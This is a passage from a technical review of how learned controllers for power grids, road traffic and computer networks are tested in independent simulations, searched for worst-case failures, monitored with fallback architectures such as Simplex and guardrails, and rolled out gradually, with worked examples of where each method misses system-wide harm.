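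Some certificates leave room for such errors. Saccani and colleagues use a small-gain condition in which the gain of the model error, one plus the gain of the grid, and the gain of the neural layer must multiply to less than 1. With the neural-layer gain of 25 used in their simulations, the product is about 0.0084, which leaves a large margin. (The paper states a gain of 10 for this calculation, but its result fits 25.) The bounds hold only while voltages stay within 10 volts of their targets. The researchers confirmed that voltages stayed within this range in their simulated runs but did not prove that they always will.

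Delay can invalidate a proof even when the rest of the model is correct. The voltage model assumes that each inverter reacts to the voltage at that moment. If the readings are one step old, the slope limit for the two-bus line halves to about 0.53. A slope of 1.0, which was stable without delay, would make a shared error grow by about 38% per step.

Equipment can also saturate, meaning it reaches a physical limit. The voltage model limits how much an inverter can change its reactive power in one step, but not the total it can supply. If a sudden load lowers the voltage by 8% and the inverters can raise it by only 2%, the voltage stays 6% too low, although the theorem predicts a return to the target. Hu and colleagues build the controller's output limits into the network before verification, so their proof covers the limited controller.

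Proofs can also fail because other participants change. If the two inverters both have a slope of 1.0 and a software update raises one of them to 1.2, errors start to grow by about 9% per step. The voltage theorem lets controllers keep learning within their limits, but the owner of one inverter may be unable to check that a neighbour's inverter stays within its limit. People are even harder to include in a proof. Zhou and colleagues represent human drivers by a fixed model learned from data, so their certificate doesn't cover drivers who start to behave differently around automated cars.

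Finally, stability may not be the property that matters. The frequency theorem proves that a grid settles where supply and demand balance, but that may be above or below the rated frequency, and slower controls then have to bring it back. A jammed road network can also be stable, so a proof of stability would not rule out the long trips in Braess's example.

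## Testing in an independent simulation

A simulation can measure what a stability proof leaves out, such as how long trips take on a jammed but stable road network. It can also include delays, equipment limits and competing users, which quickly become too complicated for a proof. But a simulation, like a proof, depends on a model. If engineers test a policy in the same model they used to train it, any error in that model affects both the training and the test, so the results won't reveal it.

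### Degrees of independence

Take the two inverters on one power line, whose real coupling is 0.9. Suppose the training simulator uses a coupling of 0.5, and training produces a gain of 1.2. In the simulator, each step multiplies an error that both buses share by 1 − 1.2 × 1.5 = −0.8, so the voltage settles. On the real line the factor is 1 − 1.2 × 1.9 = −1.28, and the error grows. Engineers can make a test more independent of the training simulator by changing any of four things:

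| What changes | What the test can reveal | Result for the two inverters |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | A policy that works only on its training cases | Settles from every starting voltage |
| Simulation program | Programming and numerical errors | Settles if both programs use a coupling of 0.5 |
| Modelling assumptions | Effects that the first model omitted or got wrong | Grows if the new model has the right coupling |
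| People | Assumptions that the first team never questioned | Grows if the new team measures the coupling itself |

A second simulator adds little evidence if it uses the same equations and numbers as the first. The same is true if a new team runs the original simulator on its standard cases.

Shields have the same problem if they forecast with the simulator used to test them, as Malik's power-grid shield did. Suppose a shield for the two inverters enforces the 5% voltage limit but assumes a coupling of 0.5. When both buses are 4% too high, it predicts that the next correction will take them to −3.2%, and allows the correction. On the real line, the voltage goes to −5.12%, which is outside the limit. A test in the training simulator would record −3.2% and count no violation.

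Training amplifies the effect of a simulator's errors because it tends to select policies that benefit from them. Suppose a designer picks the best of 1,000 policies, all with a true score of 50, and the simulator's errors shift each score by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5. The winner will score about 66. Repeating the test will give 66 again because the error comes from the simulator, not from chance in a single run. A second simulator with equally large but unrelated errors would give the winner about 50. If the two simulators shared most of their assumptions, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second would give about 63, and the designer would probably take that as confirmation.

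### Why recorded data cannot replace a simulation

Engineers often have years of records from the real system, and when they test a new policy they can replay the records of anything the policy doesn't affect. The study of five solar generators could safely replay recorded solar output, because sunshine doesn't depend on what an inverter does. Recorded voltages can't be replayed in the same way, because they depended on the controller in use at the time.

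A small example shows how much can be missing. Suppose a voltage error left alone would be a times as large at the next step, and each unit of correction removes b units of error. The old controller had a gain of 0.5, and the records show that the error halved at every step. All the records reveal is that a − 0.5b = 0.5, and many pairs of values satisfy that:

| a | b | With the old gain of 0.5 | With a new gain of 1.5 |
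|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | Error halves | Error disappears in one step |
| 1 | 1 | Error halves | Error changes sign and halves |
| 1.5 | 2 | Error halves | Error changes sign and grows by 50% |

The data are the same in all three rows, yet the new policy is excellent in the first and unstable in the last. More records from the old controller would not distinguish these cases, because its correction was always half the error.

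Random disturbances add another problem, which *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes for neural networks. Engineers sometimes can't switch off the old controller while they collect data. A humanoid robot, for example, would fall over without its balance controller. The controller's actions then become correlated with the disturbances it reacts to, and a neural network trained on the records can fail to separate their effects. Similarly, in a house with a good thermostat, the heating runs hardest on the coldest days while the rooms stay at 20 degrees. The records show almost no link between heating and room temperature, although the heating keeps the rooms warm.

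Once deployed, the new policy also takes the system into states that the old one rarely visited, where there are few records to learn from. Lippi assumes that a basic controller still keeps the system stable, and so predicts worse performance rather than instability.

One remedy is to add small test signals to the controller's actions. In the example above, a few corrections larger or smaller than half the error would be enough to work out a and b. Lippi points out that a controller that holds the system steady produces little data about how the system responds, but disturbing the system to get that data can be unsafe. Small signals also reveal little about how people respond to large changes. Drivers who ignore a slight change in one car's route may all change their own routes when thousands of cars change theirs.

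### What each kind of model can show

A power-flow calculation finds the voltages and line loadings at which a grid settles for a given supply and demand. The two inverters settle when neither makes a correction, which puts both buses exactly on target. The calculation gives this result whether the gain is 0.5, 1.5 or 15, but with a gain of 1.5, a shared error grows and the voltages never reach their targets. The calculation correctly locates the equilibrium but cannot show whether the grid will reach it.

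A time-domain simulation starts from a given state and calculates how it changes from one moment to the next, so it can show swings that grow. The length of the time step limits which swings it can show. In the study of five solar generators, the researchers recalculated the power flow each time the generators moved, which was enough to reveal an oscillation caused by those moves. Malik's simulator calculated the power flow every five minutes, so its results would not have shown voltages starting to swing within seconds of an action.

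Grid engineers use two main kinds of time-domain model. Phasor models track changes in the size and timing of the voltage wave but not the wave itself, and the usual versions assume the three phases of the supply are balanced. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models calculate the wave directly, in steps of millionths of a second, so they can include the fast electronics inside an inverter, but they need far more computing time and much more information about each device.

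Six US grid operators have argued that the usual phasor models are inadequate for grids with many inverters. Their comments appear in *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the country's high-voltage grid.

The same applies to traffic models. If the routes are fixed, adding Braess's shortcut changes nothing, because no simulated driver can take it. Engineers therefore have to decide which failure they are looking for before they choose a model. For example, a power-flow calculation is a sensible way to look for overloaded lines, but it can't reveal fast oscillations.

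### Searching for conditions in which a policy fails

Random test cases can miss a policy's weaknesses, because most are either easy or impossible for any policy. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes REGUARD, a program that searches for realistic conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best alternative known.

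A search for low scores alone would mostly turn up network outages. REGUARD instead looks for high regret. Write e for a scenario, such as a sequence of link speeds over time, and J(π; e) for the total reward that policy π earns in it. The regret of the learned controller π is

R(e) = J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e),

where π*ₑ is the policy from a reference set that does best in that scenario. If the controller scores 5 in an outage and the best alternative scores 6, the regret is only 1. If it scores 40 on a working link where an alternative scores 90, the regret is 50, and the search concentrates on scenarios like that one.

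The search uses reinforcement learning. A second policy sets the network conditions at each step and receives the regret as its reward. Operators can restrict it to realistic conditions, for example by capping the share of packets that a link loses.

Hè and colleagues tested three controllers, all trained by reinforcement learning:

- Sage is a congestion controller. Its reference is whichever of three hand-designed controllers (Cubic, BBR and NewReno) does best in the scenario.
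- Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each piece of a streamed video. Its reference tries every combination of choices for the next few pieces, knowing how fast the link will be.
- Park assigns incoming jobs to servers of different speeds. Its reference is the best of three simple rules, one of which sends each job to the server that would finish it soonest.

The table gives the average gap between each controller and its reference. The last column shows how much of the gap disappeared when the researchers added a first set of corrective rules.

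| Controller | Normal conditions | Best rival search method | REGUARD | Gap closed by first rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 79.1% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 85.0% |

The paper's summary gives losses of 43% to 64% for all three controllers, but the percentages in its results cover only Sage and Park. Pensieve's gap is reported on a logarithmic scale, so REGUARD's 4.84 represents a gap about seven times as large as 4.00 does. For Sage and Pensieve, the best rival to REGUARD was random sampling across the whole range of conditions, so even a simple search can find much that normal test cases miss.

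One of Sage's failures occurred on a fast link that occasionally lost packets. Sage slowed down sharply in response to the losses, and its throughput fell 94% below BBR's. In another scenario, the link's speed dropped from 150 megabits per second to 5. Sage cut its congestion window, the amount of data it allows in transit, from 261 packets to 11, and took more than nine seconds to get back to half the earlier size. BBR did so in 0.05 seconds. In the scenarios that REGUARD found for Park, Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle for 98% of Park's decisions.

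REGUARD creates its corrective rules by comparing the controller's actions with the reference's in the same scenario. Each rule specifies a correction and the readings that trigger it. One rule for Sage applies when packet loss is in the top 5% of its normal range, delay is in the lowest quarter, and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. Heavy loss without much delay suggests that the link is faulty rather than full, so the rule makes Sage send slightly faster. When no rule applies, the controller's action goes through unchanged. The rules act much like a shield, except that they come from past failures instead of stated limits.

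The rules might just move the failure somewhere else, so the researchers repeated the search against the protected controllers. The worst average gap they could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 15.3%, and to 3.8% after another two rounds of searching and adding rules. Under normal conditions, the rules made all three controllers slightly better, whereas retraining made Sage's gap up to 15 times as large. On hard scenarios from other search methods, the rules closed between 22% and 98.5% of the gap.

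Hè and colleagues also prove that the regret REGUARD finds is within ε + δ of the worst possible, where ε is how far the search falls short of the best search and δ is how far the reference falls short of the best policy in its class. They assume limits on both numbers without measuring them, so the theorem does not show how close the search came to the worst case. Even so, a scenario with high regret is a real failure in the simulator.

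REGUARD searches for test cases in the same environment that trained each controller, so only its choice of cases is independent, and the tests would miss an error in that environment. It also scores each controller by that controller's own reward. Sage's reward is 0.60 times the share of the link's capacity it uses, plus 0.25 times a score for low delay, minus 0.15 times a measure of packet loss. Only one flow uses the link, and the researchers leave fairness between flows to future work.

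With a second flow on the link, this reward would steer the search away from harm to the wider system. On a link of 10 megabits per second, a learned controller might take 9 and leave 1 for its neighbour, while a reference controller would take 5. Measured by the controller's own throughput, the regret is 5 − 9 = −4, so the search counts the scenario as a success and moves on. To find harm to the system, engineers would have to replace J with a system measure S:

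R(e) = S(π*ₑ; e) − S(π; e).

If S is the sum of the logarithms of the two throughputs, an even split scores 3.22 and the nine-to-one split scores 2.20. The regret is now 1.02, and the search would look for more scenarios like this one. The simulation would also have to include the other flows and their reactions, and the best reference would have to be the one with the highest S.

The corrective rules would need the same change. In the first second after the link slowed to 5 megabits per second, BBR's window averaged about 1,100 packets. If the link stayed that slow and had room to queue them all, those packets would take about 2.6 seconds to get through, and any other flow in the same queue would wait. A rule that moves Sage towards BBR's behaviour could improve Sage's score while delaying other flows.

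### What clean runs prove

A search can find failures but doesn't show how often they would occur. To estimate that, engineers need to draw test cases at random from the conditions they expect. If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

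Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how many copies of the policy are in use. If each run represents a day, one controller could fail about once every three years. A thousand controllers could have one failure a day on average, or all fail on the same day if the failures have a shared cause. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

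The runs also have to be independent. An engineer might produce 3,000 runs by combining 30 recorded days of weather with 100 random patterns of demand. If failures depend only on the weather, this amounts to 30 cases, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Rerunning the old cases after fixing a failure in the policy shows that the fix works on those cases, but the bound requires 3,000 new ones.

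Most importantly, the bound covers only the conditions that the simulator generates. If the simulator leaves out an event that happens on one day in 200 and always makes the policy fail, the real failure rate is at least 0.5%, which is five times the bound. Similarly, repeated runs with 15 cars on cruise control would not have revealed the braking that grew only in longer lines.

### Simulated drivers

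Simulators are weakest where the outcome depends on how people react. Psarou and colleagues use a well-established traffic simulator called SUMO, but give several reasons why such simulators cannot yet stand in for real streets when training route-choosing cars:

- The equations for how one car follows another are accurate but not perfect, while real traffic is noisier and includes rare events such as accidents.
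- Every simulated driver makes the same trip at the same time each day, whereas real people change their hours, stay at home or go somewhere else.
- People choose routes partly at random, and they differ from one another in ways that affect the result.
- A real network can have as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible routes, compared with two in their experiment.

Assumptions about how people behave can change which algorithm performs best in a test. In the experiment with 22 drivers, one algorithm produced the shortest average trips when the human drivers kept their habits, but the longest when they sometimes switched routes.

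Simulating Braess's example with 400 of the 4,000 drivers on the shortcut and the rest split evenly between the old routes gives an average trip of 64.7 minutes, down from 65, so the shortcut appears to help slightly. With 1,000 drivers on the shortcut the average doesn't change, and with more than 1,000 it rises. The road equations are correct in every case, so the result depends entirely on the assumption about how many drivers will change their route.

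Since nobody knows how people will react to the policy, engineers can run the test under several guesses and see whether the policy still looks good. This would catch a policy that helps only if people don't react, but it might miss one that fails because of a reaction nobody thought of.

A failure in a crude simulator is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how large the real effect would be. Psarou and colleagues argue that if learning cars cause trouble in a tiny network with fixed commutes, the trouble can only get worse in larger and less regular ones. This is reasonable but not certain, since simulations of real street layouts have found smaller effects, some of them beneficial.

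### Solar and wind plants that did not match their models

Simulation has a discouraging record for large solar and wind plants in North America, even though engineers know the physics of power grids and can look up how each controller works. These plants use conventional controllers, not learned policies, so their record is evidence only about simulation.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. According to its *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), major disturbances since 2016 had caused unexpected losses of more than 15,000 megawatts of generation. Some inverters reduce their output, pause or disconnect when the grid's voltage or frequency varies, which is when the grid most needs their power. Planning studies did not predict these events, and NERC's own studies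 could not reproduce them afterwards.

In an earlier report, NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances and named poor models and poor study practices as contributing causes. It also compared the settings that owners reported from the field with the settings in each plant's model, for 150 plants. The table shows how often they matched.

| Setting | Owner's model file | Model of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
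| Whether the plant reacts to frequency | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it reacts to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| How strongly it reacts to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before it reacts | 42% | 35% |

The models were usually right about whether a plant reacts but usually wrong about its gain, which is how strongly it reacts. An error in gain can change whether the system is stable. The two inverters with a coupling of 0.9, for example, are stable at a gain of 1.0 and unstable at 1.2.

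The percentages don't show how many studies gave a wrong answer, because some mismatches may be too small to matter. The reported field settings may also be wrong. Many owners did not have the information readily available, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants for it. Settings can also change unintentionally, and NERC asks owners to make sure software updates do not reset a plant's controls to their factory values.

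Learned policies have one advantage in simulation, which is that the simulator can run the actual neural network instead of an approximation, as Hè and colleagues did when they ran the real Sage in an emulated network. Engineers still need to know which version is installed on each device, and the model of everything around the policy can be just as wrong.

In February 2026, FERC approved stricter standards that distinguish model verification from model validation. Verification checks that a model's structure and settings match the equipment's documentation, while validation compares the model's results with measurements. A model that passes verification can still fail validation because it omits an important effect, and a model with two wrong settings can pass validation if the errors cancel out in the one event that engineers used for comparison.

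Grid planners will have to compare their steady-state and dynamic models with the grid's real behaviour at least once every 24 months. This is much better than never checking the models, but a policy retrained every week could change about 100 times between comparisons.

The new standards also require owners to supply EMT models of their plants, except for plants that start operating before the standard takes effect and whose manufacturers no longer support such models. The six grid operators objected that this exemption would leave planners unable to assess reliability accurately. NERC replied that owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to build the missing models, which could endanger the grid. FERC sided with NERC, noting that planners can use generic models instead. Generic models may be the only practical choice, but they are least likely to capture what is unusual about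 a plant. A separate standard on EMT modelling was still in development in July 2026, according to the *IBRWG Update* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator.

### Digital twins

One way to keep a model from going out of date is to update it continuously. A network digital twin is a simulated copy of a communications network that is continuously updated with measurements from the real one. Before changing a setting, a controller can test the change in the twin to predict its effect on traffic. This is useful for learned policies because a bad action in the twin harms nobody. Belter and Głąbowski cite a survey that lists keeping the twin synchronised with the network among the main practical difficulties.

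They also distinguish predicting what an action will do from deciding whether to permit it. A twin might predict that switching off a cell will bring its neighbour to 90% of capacity. If such predictions typically miss by 5 percentage points in either direction, there is roughly a 2% chance that the neighbour will overload. Whether to accept that risk depends on factors outside the prediction, such as who uses the cell, how quickly the operator could switch it back on, and how much energy the change would save.

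Several controllers that use the twin at once can also break a limit together, as the two inverters' separate shields did. Each prediction assumes that nothing else will change, so whoever grants permission has to check that nothing else has changed by the time the action takes effect.

Continuous updates don't make a twin independent either. If engineers train a policy in the twin and then use the twin to approve its actions, an error in the twin affects both training and approval, as with the shield that assumed the wrong coupling. The measurements used to update the twin also come from a network that the current controllers are running. A twin can match those measurements perfectly and still mispredict how the network will behave under a new policy, just as three different grids produced identical records under the old voltage controller.

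## Monitoring after deployment, fallback and gradual rollout

A policy that passes every test in simulation can still meet conditions that the simulation did not include. So engineers also monitor the real system, keep a simpler controller ready to take over, and introduce new policies to a few users at a time.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of pairing an unproven controller with a trusted one predates learned policies. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory that never adopted a better process because the last attempt to change its control software had stopped production. Their solution, the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them acts (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture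 to Enhance Safety*, 2025). In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put bugs into its software. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

For some tasks the monitor can check the answer directly. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a fast but unverified sorting program. If its list comes back late or out of order, a slow, verified program sorts the items instead. There may be no way to tell whether a controller's command is correct, so the monitor checks whether the safe controller could still recover from the state the command would produce, and rejects the command if not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses rules from the older 747.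 The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

This restricts what the unproven controller may do. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop. If a monitor checks it once a second, the car travels 20 metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking whenever it finds the car less than 60 metres from the wall. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to loosen such restrictions by choosing among several safe controllers and recalculating the recoverable region as conditions change. In their tests, this method kept a mobile robot safe while it ran a controller that had learned by imitating examples.

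Engineers now use the pattern in aircraft flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, however, that monitors in self-driving mostly check the safety of the single vehicle, such as whether it will hit something or leave the road. Such a monitor would not react to a traffic jam.

### Guardrails for operating systems

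An operating system divides a computer's processor, memory and storage among programs. In 2025, Saxena and colleagues proposed surrounding learned operating-system policies with "guardrails". Each guardrail consists of a property to check and an action to take when the property fails. The check runs either at fixed intervals or whenever a particular function runs. They list six properties:

| Concerns | Property | Example |
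|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | The range of recent readings matches the range in training |
| Outputs | Similar inputs give similar outputs | A congestion controller does not overreact to noisy measurements |
| Outputs | Outputs are legal | A policy does not hand out more memory than exists |
| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A policy for choosing what to keep in fast memory beats random choice |
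| Behaviour | The policy is worth its cost | Running the neural network takes less time than it saves |
| Behaviour | The system stays fair and keeps working | No program waits too long for the processor |

A guardrail can respond to a violation in four ways: log it, replace the policy with a known safe one, have the policy retrained on newer data, or stop or delay less important tasks to free up resources. Retraining happens offline, so it doesn't help immediately. REGUARD's corrective rules are a milder remedy, because they adjust individual actions and leave the policy in place.

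The researchers tested one guardrail on LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a flash drive will answer a request quickly. If it predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another drive with the same data. A wrong prediction can send a request to a slow drive, and too many of these "false submits" cancel the benefit of the model. The guardrail checked once a second whether false submits exceeded 5%, and if so turned the model off. After it triggered, the average delay fell below that of LinnOS without a guardrail. The paper plots this improvement but doesn't state its size, and the published rule has no condition for turning the model back on. The demonstration was small and covered only a policy that was failing at its own task.

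### Why checks on inputs and outputs miss harm to the system

Suppose the two inverters with a gain of 1.5 carry guardrails, and both buses are 1% too high. That is an ordinary reading, well within the range each policy met in training. The policies respond smoothly, since a reading that is 0.1% higher changes the correction by only 0.15%. The corrections are within what an inverter can supply. All the checks on inputs and outputs therefore pass, while the voltage swings grow past the 5% limit. (A check on how sharply outputs change could catch this, but only if someone set its limit using the coupling between the buses, which is information about the system and not the policy.)

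A behavioural check could be as simple as an alarm that goes off when the voltage swing has grown twice in a row. Here it would go off at 3.4%, still within the 5% limit. If both inverters then dropped to a gain of 0.5, the shared error would fall to about 0.17% at the next step.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that software could often derive a guardrail's performance measure from the policy's own reward. This would save work, but the guardrail would miss whatever the reward leaves out. A guardrail built from Aurora's reward, for example, would not measure how little Aurora left for Cubic. Only a fairness check would catch that, and they acknowledge that someone who knows the system may have to choose the limits for that check. They also suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs. That could work for a policy that starts out well, but if the policy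 is unfair from the first day, the tightened limits would still allow the unfair behaviour.

### SOL and later work

Guardrails build on *SOL*, an earlier framework for learned programs that manage cloud servers. Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues (2022) studied the management programs on Microsoft's Azure servers and built three learned ones, each with four safeguards. The safeguards discard implausible data, block predictions when the model becomes inaccurate, take a safe default action when a prediction is late, and check the effect on the server as a whole.

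One of the programs used reinforcement learning to decide when to run processors above their normal speed. The researchers broke its model so that it always chose the highest speed, then ran a job that was limited by the disk and so gained nothing from a faster processor. Power use rose by 268% without the check on the model and by 18% with it. In another test, they delayed the model's predictions by 30 seconds just as the server became idle. A version that waited for the prediction used 36% more power, while one that returned to normal speed after five seconds used 3% more.

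Wang and colleagues call the check on the whole server a lagging indicator, because customers may already be affected by the time the server fails it. They tested the safeguards on a program that moves rarely used data to slower memory and is meant to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in the fast part. On a deliberately difficult job, the program met this target 66% of the time with no safeguards and 90% with all of them. At one point, when the model stayed inaccurate for some time, the check on the whole server alone took several minutes to correct the problem. Blocking the model's predictions prevented it.

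A good monitor probably needs to check the system as well as the data and the model. Checks on the data and the model give early warning, but they cannot detect harm that arises from interactions between controllers. System checks can detect this harm, though often only after it has begun.

SOL was also tested on a smaller scale than its target setting. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single server, reasoning that the programs on different servers are independent. That is reasonable for most of what they measured, but if the same fault made thousands of servers draw more power at once, the harm might appear only in their shared power supply. Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each check to one learned program, so it can't express properties that several programs affect together, such as fairness. Guardrails can express these properties, but SOL has much more experimental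 support.

By 2026, the wider research team behind guardrails had made more progress on training than on monitoring. The team's article *LDOS*, written for SIGOPS, a professional group of operating-system researchers, describes two systems, Canopy and Galileo, that use formal verifiers and mathematical models to give learned controllers feedback during training. It also describes UNUM, which gives several network controllers a shared representation of the network so that they work better together. The article cites only the 2025 proposal for monitors that run inside the operating system, and an operating system designed around learned policies is still a goal.

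### Recording the assumptions behind a decision

A monitor could act earlier if it knew what each decision depended on. Belter and Głąbowski propose this for mobile networks, where one controller's action can undermine the reasons for another's. Their design stores each decision as

d = (a, α, δ),

where a is the action, α the assumptions under which it is acceptable, and δ the resources and other controllers it depends on. The decision is valid at time t only if the state of the network at t still satisfies α and nothing in δ has changed too much.

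In one example, an energy controller plans to switch off a carrier, one of the frequency bands that a cell uses. The plan assumes that traffic is low, the remaining capacity is enough and no other controller needs the carrier. A program that sits between the controllers and the network checks these assumptions and accepts the plan. Then a capacity controller forecasts more traffic and requests more resources. The program rechecks the plan, finds that its assumptions no longer hold, and lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. The program can also delay or reject an action, or reverse one that has already taken effect.

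A behavioural monitor would have detected the problem only after service got worse. But it is hard to find out which conditions a neural network's decision depended on. Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining the operator's rules, a record of conditions when the policy made the decision, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and the policy's track record. Where this information is incomplete, they would treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. In a busy network, that could mean reconsidering decisions constantly.

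There is also little time for checks. If a fast controller has 10 milliseconds per cycle, and takes 4 to decide and 3 to act, only 3 remain for all the checks. Comparing every pair among 50 controllers would take 1,225 comparisons, so the design compares only pairs that share a dependency. It is not known whether this is fast enough, because Belter and Głąbowski have not tested their proposed architecture at scale and leave measurements of its speed to future work.

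### Why a small pilot can look clean

Before a new controller takes over, Simplex runs it with its output monitored but unused. This is an easy way to find crashes and absurd commands. But nothing in the system reacts to an unused command, so the test cannot reveal harm that depends on such reactions.

The usual next step is to give the policy to a small share of users and expand if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a policy that is bad at its own task, but it can miss harm that depends on how many users have the policy. Sha and colleagues describe an extreme case in systems where several computers vote on each action. An upgrade has no effect while only a minority of the computers have it, however good it is, but once a majority have it, a bug in the upgrade makes the whole system fail.

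Retries are a more common example. Programs often repeat a request that gets no answer in time. Brooker (2021) notes that retries lower the daily error rate but can also turn a small outage into a lasting overload. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. A disturbance cuts its capacity to 600, users begin to retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded, so the retries continue.

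Now suppose a company adds retries for only some of its users. If a share q of them retry, the load in an outage is 700 × (1 + q):

| Share of users who retry | Load in an outage | After capacity returns to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 707 | Recovers |
| 10% | 770 | Recovers |
| 40% | 980 | Recovers slowly |
| 50% | 1,050 | Stays overloaded |
| 100% | 1,400 | Stays overloaded |

A pilot with 10% of users would show fewer errors on ordinary days, and the service would recover if an outage happened during the pilot. The company could expand to 40% with the same result, but after the next step, to 50%, an outage would make the service collapse.

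The pilot would have been more useful if it had measured load as well as failures. Failures to recover stay at zero until the threshold, but the load during an outage rises by 7 requests per second for each percentage point of users added. The service normally has 300 requests per second to spare, so an engineer could calculate from a small pilot that failures to recover would start at about 43% of users. The pilot would have to include a real or rehearsed outage, because the extra load appears only during one.

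A pilot should also measure what happens to people outside it. One way is to give the policy to different shares of drivers in comparable cities and compare only the drivers who don't have it. Suppose their average trip takes 20 minutes in a city with no pilot, 20.1 where 5% of drivers have the policy, and 20.6 where 20% do. Between the two pilot cities, the added delay grows sixfold while the share of drivers with the policy grows fourfold, so the delay at 80% may be more than four times the delay at 20%. Comparing drivers with and without the policy in one city would have missed this, because the policy affects both groups. The drawback is that cities differ in many other ways, so a reliable comparison needs a lot of them.

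Extrapolation can still fail if the policy behaves differently at scale. In the experiment with 22 drivers, trouble began only when there were three to five learning cars, and measurements of a single car would not have predicted it.

### Alarms that arrive too late

A monitor helps only if there is time to act between the alarm and the damage. If a disturbance grows by a factor g at each step, the alarm goes off at size A and damage begins at size B, the time available is

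ln(B/A) / ln(g) steps.

If the alarm goes off when the error reaches 2% and damage starts at 5%, an error that grows by 5% per step leaves almost 19 steps between the alarm and the damage. The error in the inverter example grows by 85% per step, which leaves about one and a half steps.

Designers cannot simply make the alarm more sensitive, because it would then go off by chance. Suppose a drive receives 100 requests a second and 4% of them are false submits, below the guardrail's 5% limit. The rate measured over one second would exceed the limit about 21% of the time. Over ten seconds this falls to about 5%, and over a minute to less than 0.01%. A minute's delay may be acceptable for a slow drive, but it is too long for a voltage swing that doubles every few seconds.

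Some failures give no warning. In the earlier example of three power lines, every reading stays well below the limit until one line fails and its load overloads the other two at once. Replacing the policy after a cascade doesn't restore the lines, so a monitor has to detect the risk beforehand. It can do this only by repeating the contingency check during operation, which measures spare capacity and not just current load.

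### Deciding which controller to replace

Even a timely alarm may not show which controller to replace. The fault in the two-inverter system is in the combination of gains, so lowering either inverter's gain from 1.5 to 0.5 while the other stays at 1.5 makes the error start to shrink by about 7% per step. An engineer who replaced one inverter's policy would therefore wrongly conclude that this policy alone had been at fault, whichever inverter they chose.

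Computing systems have the same problem on a larger scale. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of components that each restore order when alone but disturb one another when combined. It describes an incident in which the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, a load balancer classified it as idle and sent it more work, and the extra work kept it hot. Engineers who looked only at load would not have found the cause, because the two programs affected each other through temperature. Recording assumptions would have helped only if someone had thought to include temperature. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that finding such faults often requires an investigation after the incident.

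### When the switch to fallback is itself a shock

Replacing every suspect policy at once avoids having to identify which one is at fault, but it can cause a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) reports that these rarely cause failures in large computing systems but are a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. Huang and colleagues examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and attribute at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to them. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over half the cases engineers had to turn away some of the load to recover.

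A service can stay overloaded after a surge in demand ends, even if it has plenty of capacity for normal demand. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a service that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Users waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, demand returned to normal, but the service was still overloaded when the simulation ended half an hour later. Its queue held up to 150 requests, which take 15 seconds to clear, so the service was working on requests that users had already given up on and sent again. The service recovered when the queue was limited to 35 requests, which take 3.5 seconds to clear.

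A mass switch to fallback could trigger the same kind of failure, because the fallback is usually less capable than the policy it replaces. Suppose 20 servers each handle 100 requests a second with a learned policy and 70 with the fallback, and total demand is 1,600. Up to 13 servers can switch before capacity falls below demand. If all 20 switch, capacity falls to 1,400, requests go unanswered and users start to retry. If the retries double the load to 3,200, restoring the learned policy on every server would not end the overload, because total capacity would be only 2,000. Testing the fallback on one server at a time would not reveal this problem.

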